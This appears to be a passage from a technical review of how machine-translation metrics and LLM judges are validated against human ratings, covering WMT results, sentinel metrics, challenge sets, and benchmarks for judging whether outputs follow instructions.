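The human raters' scores for meaning and fit were closely related, but they differed by more than 20 points on 12% of items, and on 21% in conversations. These differences are frequent enough to justify reporting both scores. Scoring meaning still requires the instruction, because without it a metric can count a change the user requested as an error.

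## Agreement with human ratings as the test of a metric

Researchers trust metrics such as COMET because their scores have agreed with human ratings. The main test is WMT's yearly competition for metrics, in which people and the competing metrics score the same translations from a pool of systems. The metrics that agree best with the human ratings rank highest, and other researchers then use them to compare and train translation systems.

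### Three measures of agreement

Suppose three systems have these average scores:

| System | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 0.86 |
| B | 80 | 0.81 |
| C | 79 | 0.82 |

The oldest of the three measures is the *Pearson correlation*, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. If *h* is a system's human rating, *m* its metric score, and *h̄* and *m̄* the averages over all systems, then:

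*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) ÷ √(Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)²)

Here *r* is 0.13 ÷ 0.14, or 0.93. One very bad system can dominate this measure. Suppose the metric had ranked the three systems in exactly the wrong order, with 0.81 for A, 0.82 for B and 0.86 for C. Adding a fourth system with a human rating of 20 and a metric score of 0.30 would still give a correlation of 0.99.

*Pairwise accuracy* avoids this by looking only at the order of each pair:

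pairwise accuracy = (pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order) ÷ (all pairs)

The metric in the table ranks A and B correctly, and A and C, but ranks B and C incorrectly, so its pairwise accuracy is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. That is harsh, since the raters scored B only one point higher than C.

*Soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA), which WMT has used since 2024, takes account of how certain each ranking is. For each pair, a program repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen segments and counts how often the first system's lead comes out at least as large as it really was. The resulting *p*-value is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if it is clearly worse, and around 0.5 if the two are level. The program does this once with the human ratings and once with the metric's scores:

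SPA = 1 − average of |*p*(human) − *p*(metric)| over all pairs

With plausible *p*-values for the example, the calculation looks like this:

| Pair | *p*, human | *p*, metric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| A over C | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| B over C | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

The differences average 0.10, so SPA is 0.90. The metric still loses something for reversing B and C, but much less than before.

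These are all system-level measures. At the segment level, WMT compares pairs of translations of the same source text and counts how often the metric's ranking matches the rater's, including ties.

### Why high agreement may prove little

The argument against relying on agreement goes like this:

1. Researchers validate a metric on the outputs of a particular pool of systems.
2. Few of those outputs do the wrong task.
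3. The way a metric scores wrong-task outputs therefore has little effect on its agreement with the raters, so high agreement is little evidence that it penalizes them.

In a made-up example of the third step, raters give every wrong-task output a zero. A strict metric matches the human ratings exactly, while a lenient one gives each wrong-task output the system's average translation score.

| System | Average for genuine translations | Wrong-task outputs | Human rating and strict metric | Lenient metric |
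|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1% | 89.1 | 90 |
| B | 86 | 2% | 84.3 | 86 |
| C | 82 | 0% | 82.0 | 82 |

Both metrics rank the systems A, B, C, as the raters do, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 100%. The lenient metric would get the order wrong only if B did the wrong task more than 4.7% of the time, because B's human rating would then fall below C's. In general, if the better translator averages *a* on its genuine translations, and the other averages *b* and never does the wrong task, the raters' order reverses when the better translator's failure rate exceeds (*a* − *b*) ÷ *a*. For two systems half a point apart, a failure rate of about 0.6% is enough to reverse the order. But raters can seldom tell such close systems apart with confidence, so SPA penalizes a metric only slightly for misordering them.

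The segment-level measure is not much more sensitive. If 1% of outputs do the wrong task, about 2% of pairs contain one. A metric that ordered those pairs at random would score one percentage point lower than one that ordered them all correctly, and it could easily make up that point by ordering the other pairs slightly better.

The argument also depends on the assumption that a metric's accuracy on ordinary translations doesn't carry over to wrong-task outputs. If it did, high agreement with human ratings would be good indirect evidence that the metric catches these failures. Accuracy may carry over for some failures, but COMET gives near-normal scores to Russian translations when the task called for Ukrainian, so it doesn't carry over for all of them.

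How much a rare failure matters also depends on the measure. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) proposes valuing a metric by the human rating work it saves. People rate a sample of the outputs, the metric scores all of them, and the human ratings are used to correct the metric's bias. When the unrated set is much larger than the sample, the share of ratings saved in comparing two systems is roughly *r*², where *r* is the correlation across segments between the systems' difference in human score and their difference in metric score.

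Squaring differences gives large ones a lot of weight. Suppose the human score difference between two systems varies across segments with a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100). One system also does the wrong task on 1% of segments and loses 85 points each time. These failures add 0.01 × 0.99 × 85², or about 72, to the variance. A metric that tracked the ordinary differences perfectly but missed the failures would reduce the number of human ratings needed by only 100 ÷ 172, or 58%, instead of 100%. Missing the failures might not change its pairwise accuracy at all. The field moved to order-based measures to stop outliers from dominating the result, but these measures also give little weight to rare, severe failures.

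The correction that Gao and colleagues use makes the comparison between systems correct on average, even if the metric is badly biased. But a small sample can still miss the failure. If 1% of outputs fail, a random sample of 100 will include no failures 37% of the time.

### How the pool changes the ranking of metrics

The first premise matters because a different pool can favour different metrics. Shayegh and Kazemi studied this for adequacy and fluency, using WMT data from 2021 to 2024. Their balance parameter β compares how much the systems in a pool differ on each:

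β = σ²(adequacy) ÷ (σ²(adequacy) + σ²(fluency))

Here σ² is the variance of the systems' average error scores. If β is close to 1, the systems differ mainly in adequacy, so the overall human ranking mostly reflects adequacy and metrics sensitive to it do well. If β is close to 0, the ranking mostly reflects fluency. Variance is the right quantity for a test that compares systems in pairs because it is proportional to the average squared gap between pairs of systems.

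The parameter can be adjusted by giving some systems more weight than others. Suppose three systems have these penalty points:

| System | Adequacy errors | Fluency errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 |

With equal weights, the two variances are the same and β is 0.5. With weights of 0.4 for A and B and 0.2 for C, the variances are 0.96 and 0.64, so β rises to 0.6. C is the only system with a different fluency score, so reducing its weight makes fluency matter less. Many sets of weights give the same β, and Shayegh and Kazemi wrote an algorithm that finds the set closest to equal. They measure the loss from reweighting by the effective number of systems, 1 ÷ Σ*w*². In this example it is 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8 instead of 3.

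To check that β works as intended, researchers shifted the scores of real metrics toward adequacy and away from fluency by known amounts. In all 11 datasets, raising β made the test more likely to rank the versions that leaned toward adequacy above the others.

They then reweighted the pools and compared several versions of MetricX and xCOMET. For English to German in 2024, the ranking of the metrics hardly changed. For Chinese to English in 2023, it changed repeatedly as β varied, even though the effective number of systems stayed within one of the full 15. A modest change in the weights could therefore change which metric ranked first.

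Reweighting can't fix every problem with a pool of systems. In the Japanese-to-Chinese data from 2024, most pairs of systems had a similar balance of adequacy and fluency differences, so reweighting could barely change β. Even with β fixed, the ranking of metrics was still sensitive to the choice of systems. Shayegh and Kazemi have not identified the main cause.

They did not study wrong-task outputs, but the same reasoning applies. If every system in a pool did the wrong task 2% of the time, a metric could miss every failure and still rank the systems correctly. No choice of weights would reveal the misses, because weights can only emphasize differences that the pool already contains.

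### The 2025 competition

The 2025 competition was a much harder test, with 16 language pairs instead of the previous three and longer texts that the organisers selected for difficulty. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report some surprising results. These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations:

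| Metric | SPA, all systems | SPA, without systems likely to be tuned on metrics | Segment-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.352 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |

At the system level, the best LLM judges ranked first, and chrF, one of the oldest metrics in the test, beat COMET-22 and MetricX-25. At the segment level, chrF ranked near the top, while the LLM judges did worse than COMET-22 and MetricX-25.

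The middle column helps explain chrF's lead. Some translation systems had probably used learned metrics in training or to select their outputs, which inflates their scores on those metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have done this, mostly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services, chrF's lead over COMET-22 shrank from 0.080 to 0.016. The metrics and human ratings stayed the same, so most of the lead came from the choice of systems. Replacing SPA with ordinary pairwise accuracy made almost no difference.

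Lavie and colleagues suggest that the segment-level results may be due to harder and longer texts, fewer segments, and a wider range of languages and translation quality, but they do not settle on an explanation. Reference quality also mattered, especially for chrF, whose SPA was 0.15 lower in language pairs with poor reference translations than in pairs with excellent ones. The corresponding drop for GPT-4.1 was 0.03.

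### Metrics that receive only part of the input

A metric can agree with human ratings to some extent without comparing the output with the source. Perrella and colleagues introduced *sentinel metrics* in 2024 to measure how much agreement is possible this way. Like COMET, these metrics are trained on human ratings, but they lack essential information. One version receives only the output, and another receives only the source, so it scores a translation without having it as input. If a sentinel does well when tested against human ratings, the test is too easy or rewards the wrong things.

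In 2025 the source-only sentinel had an SPA of 0.509, about the same as guessing. The output-only sentinel reached 0.572, higher than CometKiwi's 0.526, even though CometKiwi receives both the source and the output. It also scored slightly higher than CometKiwi at the segment level, 0.494 to 0.484. With the systems that were probably tuned on metrics excluded, the output-only sentinel's SPA rose to 0.684, compared with 0.551 for CometKiwi and 0.840 for GPT-4.1.

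Lavie and colleagues point out that the sentinels ranked low overall, as they should. This is reassuring about the best metrics, because a score based on the output alone could not have matched them. But CometKiwi, which is widely used, ranked below a metric with no access to the source.

"Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Canberra" is a perfect translation of "The capital of Australia is Canberra", but if the source is "What is the capital of Australia?", it answers the question instead of translating it. The output-only sentinel must give it the same score in both cases, so it is a real example of a metric that can't detect this failure and still agrees with human ratings better than an established metric does.

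Some recent LLM-based metrics deliberately separate these judgments. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a metric that prompts GPT-4.1 mini three times. It checks fluency and consistent naming from the output alone, and accuracy from the source and output together. The Canberra sentence should pass the first two checks, so only the accuracy check could detect the wrong task.

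### Refusals among real submissions

The second premise is not always true. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the outputs of eight LLMs across eight language pairs in the 2024 competition. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label outputs that refused to translate, offered several translations or added commentary. A manual check found that about 90% of the labels were correct.

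Refusals were the most common type overall. The main triggers were text that seemed harmful or copyrighted, and material that isn't ordinary language, such as web addresses, emojis and code. Claude 3.5 mostly refused because of safety or copyright, while Gemini both refused and added commentary. GPT-4 almost never did either. Some models returned nothing instead of explaining a refusal. Most of the commentary offered alternative translations for short texts with little context, so those outputs did the right task but included extra text.

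To measure the effect on scores, Briakou and colleagues removed every source segment where at least one of the eight models had refused or added material. This removed less than 13% of the segments in each language. The table gives average error scores for translation from English, where lower is better.

| | Gemini, all segments | Gemini, after removal | GPT-4, all segments | GPT-4, after removal |
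|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, human MQM | 2.20 | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| German, MetricX-23 | 1.57 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Spanish, human MQM | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Spanish, MetricX-23 | 2.84 | 1.96 | 2.07 | 2.00 |

GPT-4's scores barely changed, so the removed segments were not especially hard to translate. Gemini's scores improved a lot, and on MetricX-23 it went from being in the top group for two of the eight languages to six. Both the raters and the metric had therefore penalized its refusals and commentary heavily enough to change the rankings.

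This counts against the argument, at least for that year and these kinds of output. A metric that gave refusals good scores would have ranked Gemini too high and lost some agreement with the raters. However, MetricX-23 and the raters differed in how much they penalized these outputs. In German, the removal improved Gemini's human score by 0.84 points but its MetricX-23 score by only 0.26, although MetricX is meant to predict MQM scores. In Spanish, the metric's score changed more than the human one, but the Spanish raters had marked very few errors of any kind.

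Briakou and colleagues object that the penalties are unfair to models that offer useful alternatives. This is a fair objection for commentary, but a refusal leaves the user without a translation, so a severe penalty seems right. Their other objection is more serious for testing a metric against these ratings. Raters most often labelled the refusals and commentary as additions, omissions or non-translations, and the penalties for these categories range from 5 to 25 points. Two raters could therefore agree that an output was useless but give it very different scores, and a metric can't match both scores.

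### Wrong languages in the 2025 pool

In 2025, systems often wrote in the wrong language or script for some language pairs. They produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, and Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The organisers had used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would rate, and this filter flagged no major problems. Such a filter can make the pool of rated systems misleading, because it tends to remove the failures that metrics detect and keep the ones they miss.

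Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified catastrophic translations, defined as those that humans rated below 10 out of 100. For each metric and language, they chose the score threshold that worked best in hindsight. They measured success by F1, which is high only if a metric finds most of the catastrophic translations and raises few false alarms.

| Scorer | Average SPA | F1, Egyptian Arabic | F1, Bhojpuri | F1, Serbian |
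|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | – | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| TASER-No-Ref | 0.833 | 76% | 36% | 23% |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.811 | 76% | 25% | 29% |
| chrF | 0.789 | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.509 | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The 76% for Arabic is less impressive than it looks, because the source-only sentinel achieves it without receiving the translation. It presumably does so by flagging every output, which works that well when most outputs are catastrophic. If a share *s* of the outputs is catastrophic, flagging every output gives an F1 of 2*s* ÷ (1 + *s*), so 76% implies that *s* is about 61%. The premise that failures are rare is therefore false for this language pair.

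TASER-No-Ref and GEMBA-v2, two LLM-based metrics, were among the best at ranking systems, but at finding catastrophic translations in Arabic they did no better than flagging every translation. CometKiwi was near the bottom at ranking systems but among the best automatic metrics at finding catastrophic translations in all three languages. Its input doesn't specify the target language, so it isn't clear why it did well. Average agreement with human ratings across the 14 language pairs was a poor guide to how well a metric finds catastrophic translations, partly because each pair contributes only one-fourteenth of the average.

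Not every catastrophic translation was in the wrong language, and a low score can have other causes. chrF's 17% for Serbian is also odd, because Latin and Cyrillic text have almost no characters in common. Raters may have given many of the Latin-script translations more than 10 points, in which case chrF's low scores for them would have counted as false alarms.

The 2026 competition should provide a better test, because its raters count a failure to follow instructions as an error. The results on how well metrics agreed with those raters were not yet available when entrants wrote their papers. Kim and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with their scores, and Garland and Berger did not yet know which of their two versions had done better.

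WMT also added a task in which metrics must label each segment as error-free or not, which is close to what a user needs to know before publishing a translation. But the task's score depends only on the numbers of right and wrong labels, so approving a refusal lowers the score no more than approving a translation with one minor mistake. If refusals are rare, a metric could approve all of them and still score well.

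### Challenge sets

A more direct test collects the failures on purpose. A *challenge set* typically consists of pairs of outputs that differ in one known error, and a metric passes on a pair if it gives the correct version a higher score. Each type of error gets its own result, so its rarity in ordinary data doesn't matter. WMT invites researchers to submit such sets, has the entrants score them along with the regular test data, and returns the scores for analysis.

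In 2022, He and colleagues had already used this method in stress tests. They damaged translations, summaries and other generated texts in known ways, such as by cutting them short, and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. Most of these tests lower the quality of a text without changing its task. ACES, a translation challenge set from the same year, covers 68 kinds of error, including sentences left in the source language and translations into a similar but wrong language. Both are wrong-task outputs, but ACES has no category for answering the source instead of translating it.

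Recent sets have the same gap. The four submitted in 2025 contain about 306,000 items, most of them about gender bias. Only MSLC25, with 369 items, includes text in the wrong language. CoDrift, with 3,326 items, comes closer to testing whether metrics catch a model answering a question instead of translating it. Its outputs begin as faithful translations and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text, and CometKiwi and MetricX often gave them high scores. A translated question followed by its answer would be similar, but an answer alone would not, because no part of it is a faithful translation.

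*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set that shows why separate results are useful. It has 1,031 pairs covering eight types of error and 334 pairs with harmless changes, such as dividing the sentences differently. In one type of error, the output is in modern Chinese instead of English.

MetricX-24 was judged the best metric overall, yet both it and its reference-free version penalized modern Chinese less than any other error in the set, and even less than the harmless changes. COMET-22, chrF and the LLM judges penalized modern Chinese heavily. All the metrics had passed an easier preliminary test with an unrelated translation and a translation with shuffled words as the alternatives, so detecting obvious failures did not guarantee detecting this one.

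Quinjica and colleagues also conclude that some metrics score translations with errors, such as a missing subject, higher than the correct versions. Their figures don't clearly support this. They standardized each metric's score changes, which normally means subtracting the metric's average change, so a negative figure may mean only that the score fell less than average, not that it rose. The result for modern Chinese doesn't have this problem, because it compares different changes within the same metric.

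Pairing the reference translations with the reference answers in Miceli-Barone and Sun's dataset would give a challenge set for testing whether a metric scores translations above answers. But a metric could score a perfect translation above an answer just by matching words. A harder test would pair a clumsy but usable translation with a fluent answer, much as LLMBar, a challenge set for LLM judges, pairs a response that follows the instruction with a more polished one that doesn't.

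Another useful test would keep the output the same and change the source. A metric could score the Canberra sentence once as a translation of the English statement and once as a translation of the question, with a suitable reference each time if it needs one. The second score should be much lower. Fluency can't account for the difference, because the German is identical in both cases.

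## LLM judges that are shown the instruction

An LLM judge can receive the instruction along with the output, so it has the information that BLEU and COMET lack. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tested how well judges use it. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of outputs. In each pair, only one output follows the instruction, and the judge has to choose it. The instructions are general requests to a chatbot, not translation tasks.

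### Good answers to a different request

The 134 pairs in LLMBar's Neighbor set come closest to a model answering a question instead of translating it. For each pair, the researchers took an instruction from an existing collection and found the most similar one in the same collection, excluding any so close that they might mean the same thing. The output that does the right task is a response to the original instruction from a fairly weak model, a 7B version of LLaMA. The other output is the collection's own response to the neighbouring instruction, written by a stronger model or a person.

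One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. Its neighbour asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube. The correct output is simply "96", and the other is a two-sentence explanation of the formula. The explanation is fluent and on topic, but it is a wrong-task output, because the user wanted a number. (The weak model had actually written 144, which the researchers corrected by hand.)

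LLMBar has 185 other adversarial pairs, built in similar ways. In one, the user asks what "smaller fish to fry" means and the deviating output explains "bigger fish to fry" instead. The remaining 100 pairs, called the Natural set, come from older collections of human preferences. The researchers removed or edited any pair where the choice was a matter of taste.

Each judge received every pair twice, once in each order. These are the percentages of correct choices by GPT-4, where guessing would give 50%:

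| Prompt | Neighbor | Average of adversarial sets | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.2 | 73.1 | 93.5 |
| Rules | 78.7 | 80.8 | 95.5 |
| Rules, with an explanation before the choice | 75.0 | 76.6 | 94.5 |
| Rules and self-written criteria | 83.2 | 82.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules and a self-written reference | 80.6 | 82.6 | 95.5 |
| Rules, self-written criteria and reference | 85.4 | 82.8 | 96.0 |

Under the rules, the judge should first consider how precisely each output carries out the instruction, and only then its helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. The rules also require an output to contain neither more nor less than the user requested. For the self-written criteria, GPT-4 first wrote up to three questions about the instruction, such as whether the output gives exactly three health tips. For the self-written reference, it carried out the instruction itself and then compared the outputs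 with its own.

The plain prompt also contained the instruction and asked which output was better for it. GPT-4 still chose the wrong-task output 35.8% of the time on the Neighbor set, so giving a judge the instruction is not enough. Adding the rules alone reduced this to 21.3%, probably because the plain prompt didn't specify which qualities mattered most. Adding criteria and a reference as well reduced it to 14.6%.

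Two experts agreed on 94% of a random sample of 80 pairs from the whole benchmark. There is no separate figure for the Neighbor set. Agreement is a stricter measure than each expert's accuracy. If each expert is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 94% when *p* is about 97%. GPT-4 was therefore probably a little further behind the experts than the difference in raw percentages. But both experts were among the paper's authors, and ordinary raters might do worse.

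With the plain prompt, ChatGPT chose correctly on only 17.9% of the Neighbor pairs, far worse than guessing. This is partly because of how the researchers selected the pairs. Four ChatGPT-based judges had assessed each candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct. The benchmark therefore can't show how often ChatGPT would choose wrongly on ordinary outputs.

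The filtering doesn't fully explain the low accuracy, though. Zeng and colleagues also tested a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to predict which output people prefer. It played no part in the filtering, yet it chose correctly on only 38.1% of the Neighbor pairs. The qualities that caused ChatGPT's errors seem to have caused errors in other scorers too.

### Newer judges on the same kind of test

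GPT-4's scores are now three years old. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran five judge models on LLMBar and concluded that it is approaching saturation as models improve. Their accuracy figures average over all LLMBar pairs, including the easy Natural ones, so they don't show how a current judge handles the Neighbor set.

LLMBar is still difficult for small judges. *VERA* (2026) describes a method for retraining judges that concentrates on their mistakes. On the adversarial sets, the retrained Qwen3 8B averaged 65% and the retrained Qwen3 14B averaged 70%, both below the 73% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with the plain prompt. With more conventional training, the same two models reached 60% and 57%.

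Large models from 2025 also had trouble judging whether outputs followed finer instructions. In one part of RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark, the judge must pick the one output of four that obeys a precise instruction. *VERA* quotes published scores of 61.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 41.9% for Claude Opus 4 and 39.7% for GPT-4.1, where guessing would give 25%.

Wen and colleagues also describe RewardBench 2 as nearly saturated, which seems inconsistent with these scores. This may be partly because they scored it pair by pair. To choose the best of four outputs, a judge has to rank it above each of the other three. If the judge gets each comparison right 85% of the time, independently, it will choose the best output only 0.85³, or 61%, of the time. The same judge can therefore look nearly perfect or mediocre depending on how many outputs it has to compare.

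### Finding the requirement an output breaks

A developer often needs to know whether a single output followed its instruction and, if not, what it got wrong. Wen and colleagues tested this with 842 instructions and 6,011 outputs from 16 models. They broke each instruction into a checklist averaging 5.4 requirements. Human annotators, or in some cases a program, marked whether each output met each requirement. In most failures, the output violated a constraint rather than doing the wrong task.

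The judge received the checklist and had to give the same yes-or-no verdicts. Wen and colleagues calculated one F1 score for requirements the output met and another for those it failed to meet. F1 combines precision and recall the way ROUGE-L does.

They also gave each output a quality score equal to the share of its requirements that the judge marked as met, and measured how well these scores ranked the outputs. The ranking test used only pairs in which one output met every requirement that the other met and at least one more.

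| Judge | F1, kept | F1, broken | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.854 | 0.393 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |
| A judge that always answers "followed" | about 0.855 | 0 | – |

The last row is calculated rather than measured. Always giving the more common verdict earns a high F1, as flagging every Egyptian Arabic translation did. The outputs met 74.6% of their requirements, so always answering "met" would score 2 × 0.746 ÷ (1 + 0.746), or about 0.855. The benchmark calculates F1 for each example before averaging, so the exact figure would differ slightly.

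Several open models score about the same on kept requirements as this useless judge, and even Gemini 3 Pro is only about 0.05 ahead. Scores on broken requirements differ much more. Suppose the outputs break 254 of 1,000 requirements. If Gemini 3 Pro missed as many broken requirements as it raised false alarms, an F1 of 0.681 would mean it found about 173 and missed 81. On the same assumption, the human annotators would find 189 and miss 65.

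The rank correlation is Kendall's, which depends on how many pairs of outputs the judge puts in the right order. Without ties, a correlation of 0.609 would mean that the judge ordered about 80% of pairs correctly, and the human figure of 0.755 would mean about 88%. Judges ranked outputs from stronger models less accurately, probably because those outputs were better and differed less. More capable models than Gemini 3 Pro have since come out, so today's best judges may do better, but the outputs they judge have improved too.

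Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in *MCJudgeBench*. Their annotators checked 653 requirements from 141 instructions and labelled 555 as met, 65 as broken and 33 as partly met. In one example, the user asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The output includes "A fox hops near a lone tree", which is grammatical but contains the letter four times.

A judge that always answered "yes" would be right on 555 of the 653 requirements, or 85.0%. Eight of the eleven judge settings that Lee and colleagues tested were less accurate than that. A judge scores below 85.0% only if its false alarms (met requirements that it labels as unmet) outnumber the failures it correctly identifies. GPT-5.2 without reasoning scored 77.5%, so it had about 49 more false alarms than correctly identified failures.

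Judges can therefore be too strict as well as too lenient. They flagged some requirements that the output had met, but they also labelled more of the partly met requirements as fully met than as partly met. They still did better than always answering "yes", with F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.64, averaged over the three labels, compared with 0.31. The differences between individual models are less certain because the dataset contains only 98 failures.

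### When polish misleads the judge

These errors have several possible causes, which call for different solutions. One possible cause is that judges give too much credit to good writing. In an LLMBar example, the user asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. One output says there was an independence referendum. The other is a long paragraph about the region's location, culture and independence movement that never mentions the vote. A judge that rewards detail might choose the paragraph.

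The explanations GPT-4 wrote before choosing support this account. Zeng and colleagues found that they often showed an even stronger bias towards the more polished output, which may be why asking for an explanation lowered accuracy. The rules that put the instruction first raised accuracy.

Differences in polish can't explain all the errors, though. In *IF-RewardBench*, a single model wrote all the outputs for a given instruction, and annotators removed pairs that differed significantly in style or writing quality. Judges still ranked many of the remaining pairs incorrectly. Warning judges in general terms to ignore style would probably help less with these pairs than with the Neighbor set.

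### When a requirement is easy to miss

A judge may also overlook part of the instruction, especially if it is long or spread over several messages. Wen and colleagues tested some judges both with the checklist and without it. Without the checklist, the judge compared the outputs two at a time and had to work out the requirements itself. These are the rank correlations for requests in a single message, for conversations, and for cases where the output also had to follow a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator gives it:

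| Judge | Single message, without / with checklist | Conversation, without / with checklist | System prompt, without / with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.589 / 0.561 | 0.460 / 0.599 | 0.489 / 0.555 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.521 / 0.523 | 0.438 / 0.510 | 0.410 / 0.523 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.397 / 0.359 | 0.257 / 0.412 | 0.208 / 0.415 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.189 / 0.244 | 0.163 / 0.259 | 0.035 / 0.352 |

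The checklist helped all four of these judges when the requirements were in different places, but it made little difference to the two strongest when the whole request was in one message. This is consistent with judges usually being able to identify the requirements in a single message but losing track of them in a longer exchange. The comparison is imperfect because the judges scored outputs one requirement at a time with the checklist but compared outputs in pairs without it.

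Judges can also apply the wrong instruction. Wen and colleagues found that some verdicts on short conversations were wrong because the judge failed to distinguish between the priority of the system prompt and the user's message. Suppose an operator tells a chatbot to always reply in English, and a user asks for German. A judge that considers only the user's message would mark an English reply as a failure, even though the chatbot followed the higher-priority instruction.

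Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of problem in *TOD-ProcBench*, using customer-service conversations. They treated the human agents' replies as examples that followed company policy. To create violations, they had an LLM change a rule in the policy, such as the number of days a customer should wait for a parcel, and then rewrite the agent's reply as little as possible so that it followed the altered rule. These replies are fluent and correct for a slightly different instruction, much like the polished outputs in the Neighbor set. A manual check confirmed 87% of them as violations.

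The best of six judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified 76.1% of the replies correctly when it received the relevant part of the policy, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second version, similar to the informal test of hiding an instruction and guessing it from the output, the judge first identified the rule that the reply seemed to be following and then checked whether it matched the correct one. Claude's accuracy fell to 73.0%, and that of Llama 3.3 70B fell from 72.8% to 56.4%. Inferring the instruction from the output is a useful way to define a wrong-task output, but in this experiment it detected violations less accurately than checking the reply directly against the rule.

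These judges are now fairly old, and they may have erred partly because the violations were more polished than the compliant replies. An LLM wrote the violations, while the compliant replies are chat messages that people typed, often in lower case.

A checklist also has to include the task itself. Suppose a user wants "What is the capital of Australia?" translated into German in fewer than ten words, without commentary. A full checklist would have four items: the output translates the question, is in German, has fewer than ten words and contains no commentary. The answer "Die Hauptstadt von Australien ist Canberra" meets the last three and gets a quality score of 0.75, the same as a correct translation followed by an unwanted note. If the checklist covers only the added constraints, that answer gets a perfect score.

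Even a complete checklist doesn't remove all the errors. Gemini 3 Pro received every requirement in a list that people had checked, but its F1 for detecting broken requirements was only 0.681. It must sometimes have failed to tell whether the output met a requirement it had been given. For requirements such as avoiding the letter "e", a short program would be more reliable.

### When the instruction is unclear

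LLM judges and people sometimes disagree about what an instruction means. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) studied ways of steering models towards or away from particular topics. To check their LLM judge, OLMo2-32B, they scored about 1,200 outputs themselves. Like the judge, they gave each output a score from 0 to 2 for how well it followed its instruction.

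In 176 cases, about 15% of the total, the judge gave full marks for following the instruction and the human rater gave a score of 1. In a typical case, the instruction was "Explain a belief" and the output explained what the word "belief" means. The judge accepted this definition, but the raters thought the model should have picked a particular belief and explained it.

The raters' reading is probably more natural, but the judge's is not absurd. Agreement on this score, measured by a weighted kappa, was 0.456, compared with 0.620 for fluency, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Macocco and colleagues report that agreement on following instructions is close to agreement on the other scores once they account for this one type of mismatch.

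A stronger judge won't necessarily solve this problem, because it can identify both readings of an ambiguous instruction and still choose the one the rater didn't have in mind. A clearer instruction would help, as would a note telling the judge which reading to use. "Translate this question into German" is much less ambiguous, so a judge that accepts the Canberra sentence has probably made an error.

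Unclear requirements also limit how well people do. In *IF-RewardBench*, the annotators who provided the human baseline had an F1 of 0.744 against the reference labels on broken requirements, compared with 0.681 for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the human errors were no doubt carelessness, but others probably reflect real differences of opinion. The LLM judges were best at checking numbers and formats and worst at checking requirements about style and social situation, where they also fell furthest behind people.

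### More reasoning and more votes

The best reply to these results is that judges improve with better prompts, more capable models and more time to reason, and the evidence partly supports it. Better prompts cut GPT-4's error rate on the Neighbor set from 36% to 15%, and a checklist made Qwen3 32B much better at ranking outputs that had to follow a system prompt. Larger models in the same family generally did better on *IF-RewardBench*.

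Reasoning before the verdict also helps modern models. When Wen and colleagues turned off GLM-4.6's reasoning, its rank correlation with a checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284. All four models that Lee and colleagues tested both ways had a higher average F1 with reasoning. GPT-4's result on LLMBar was different, perhaps because GPT-4 only wrote a brief explanation, whereas developers have since trained models to reason at length.

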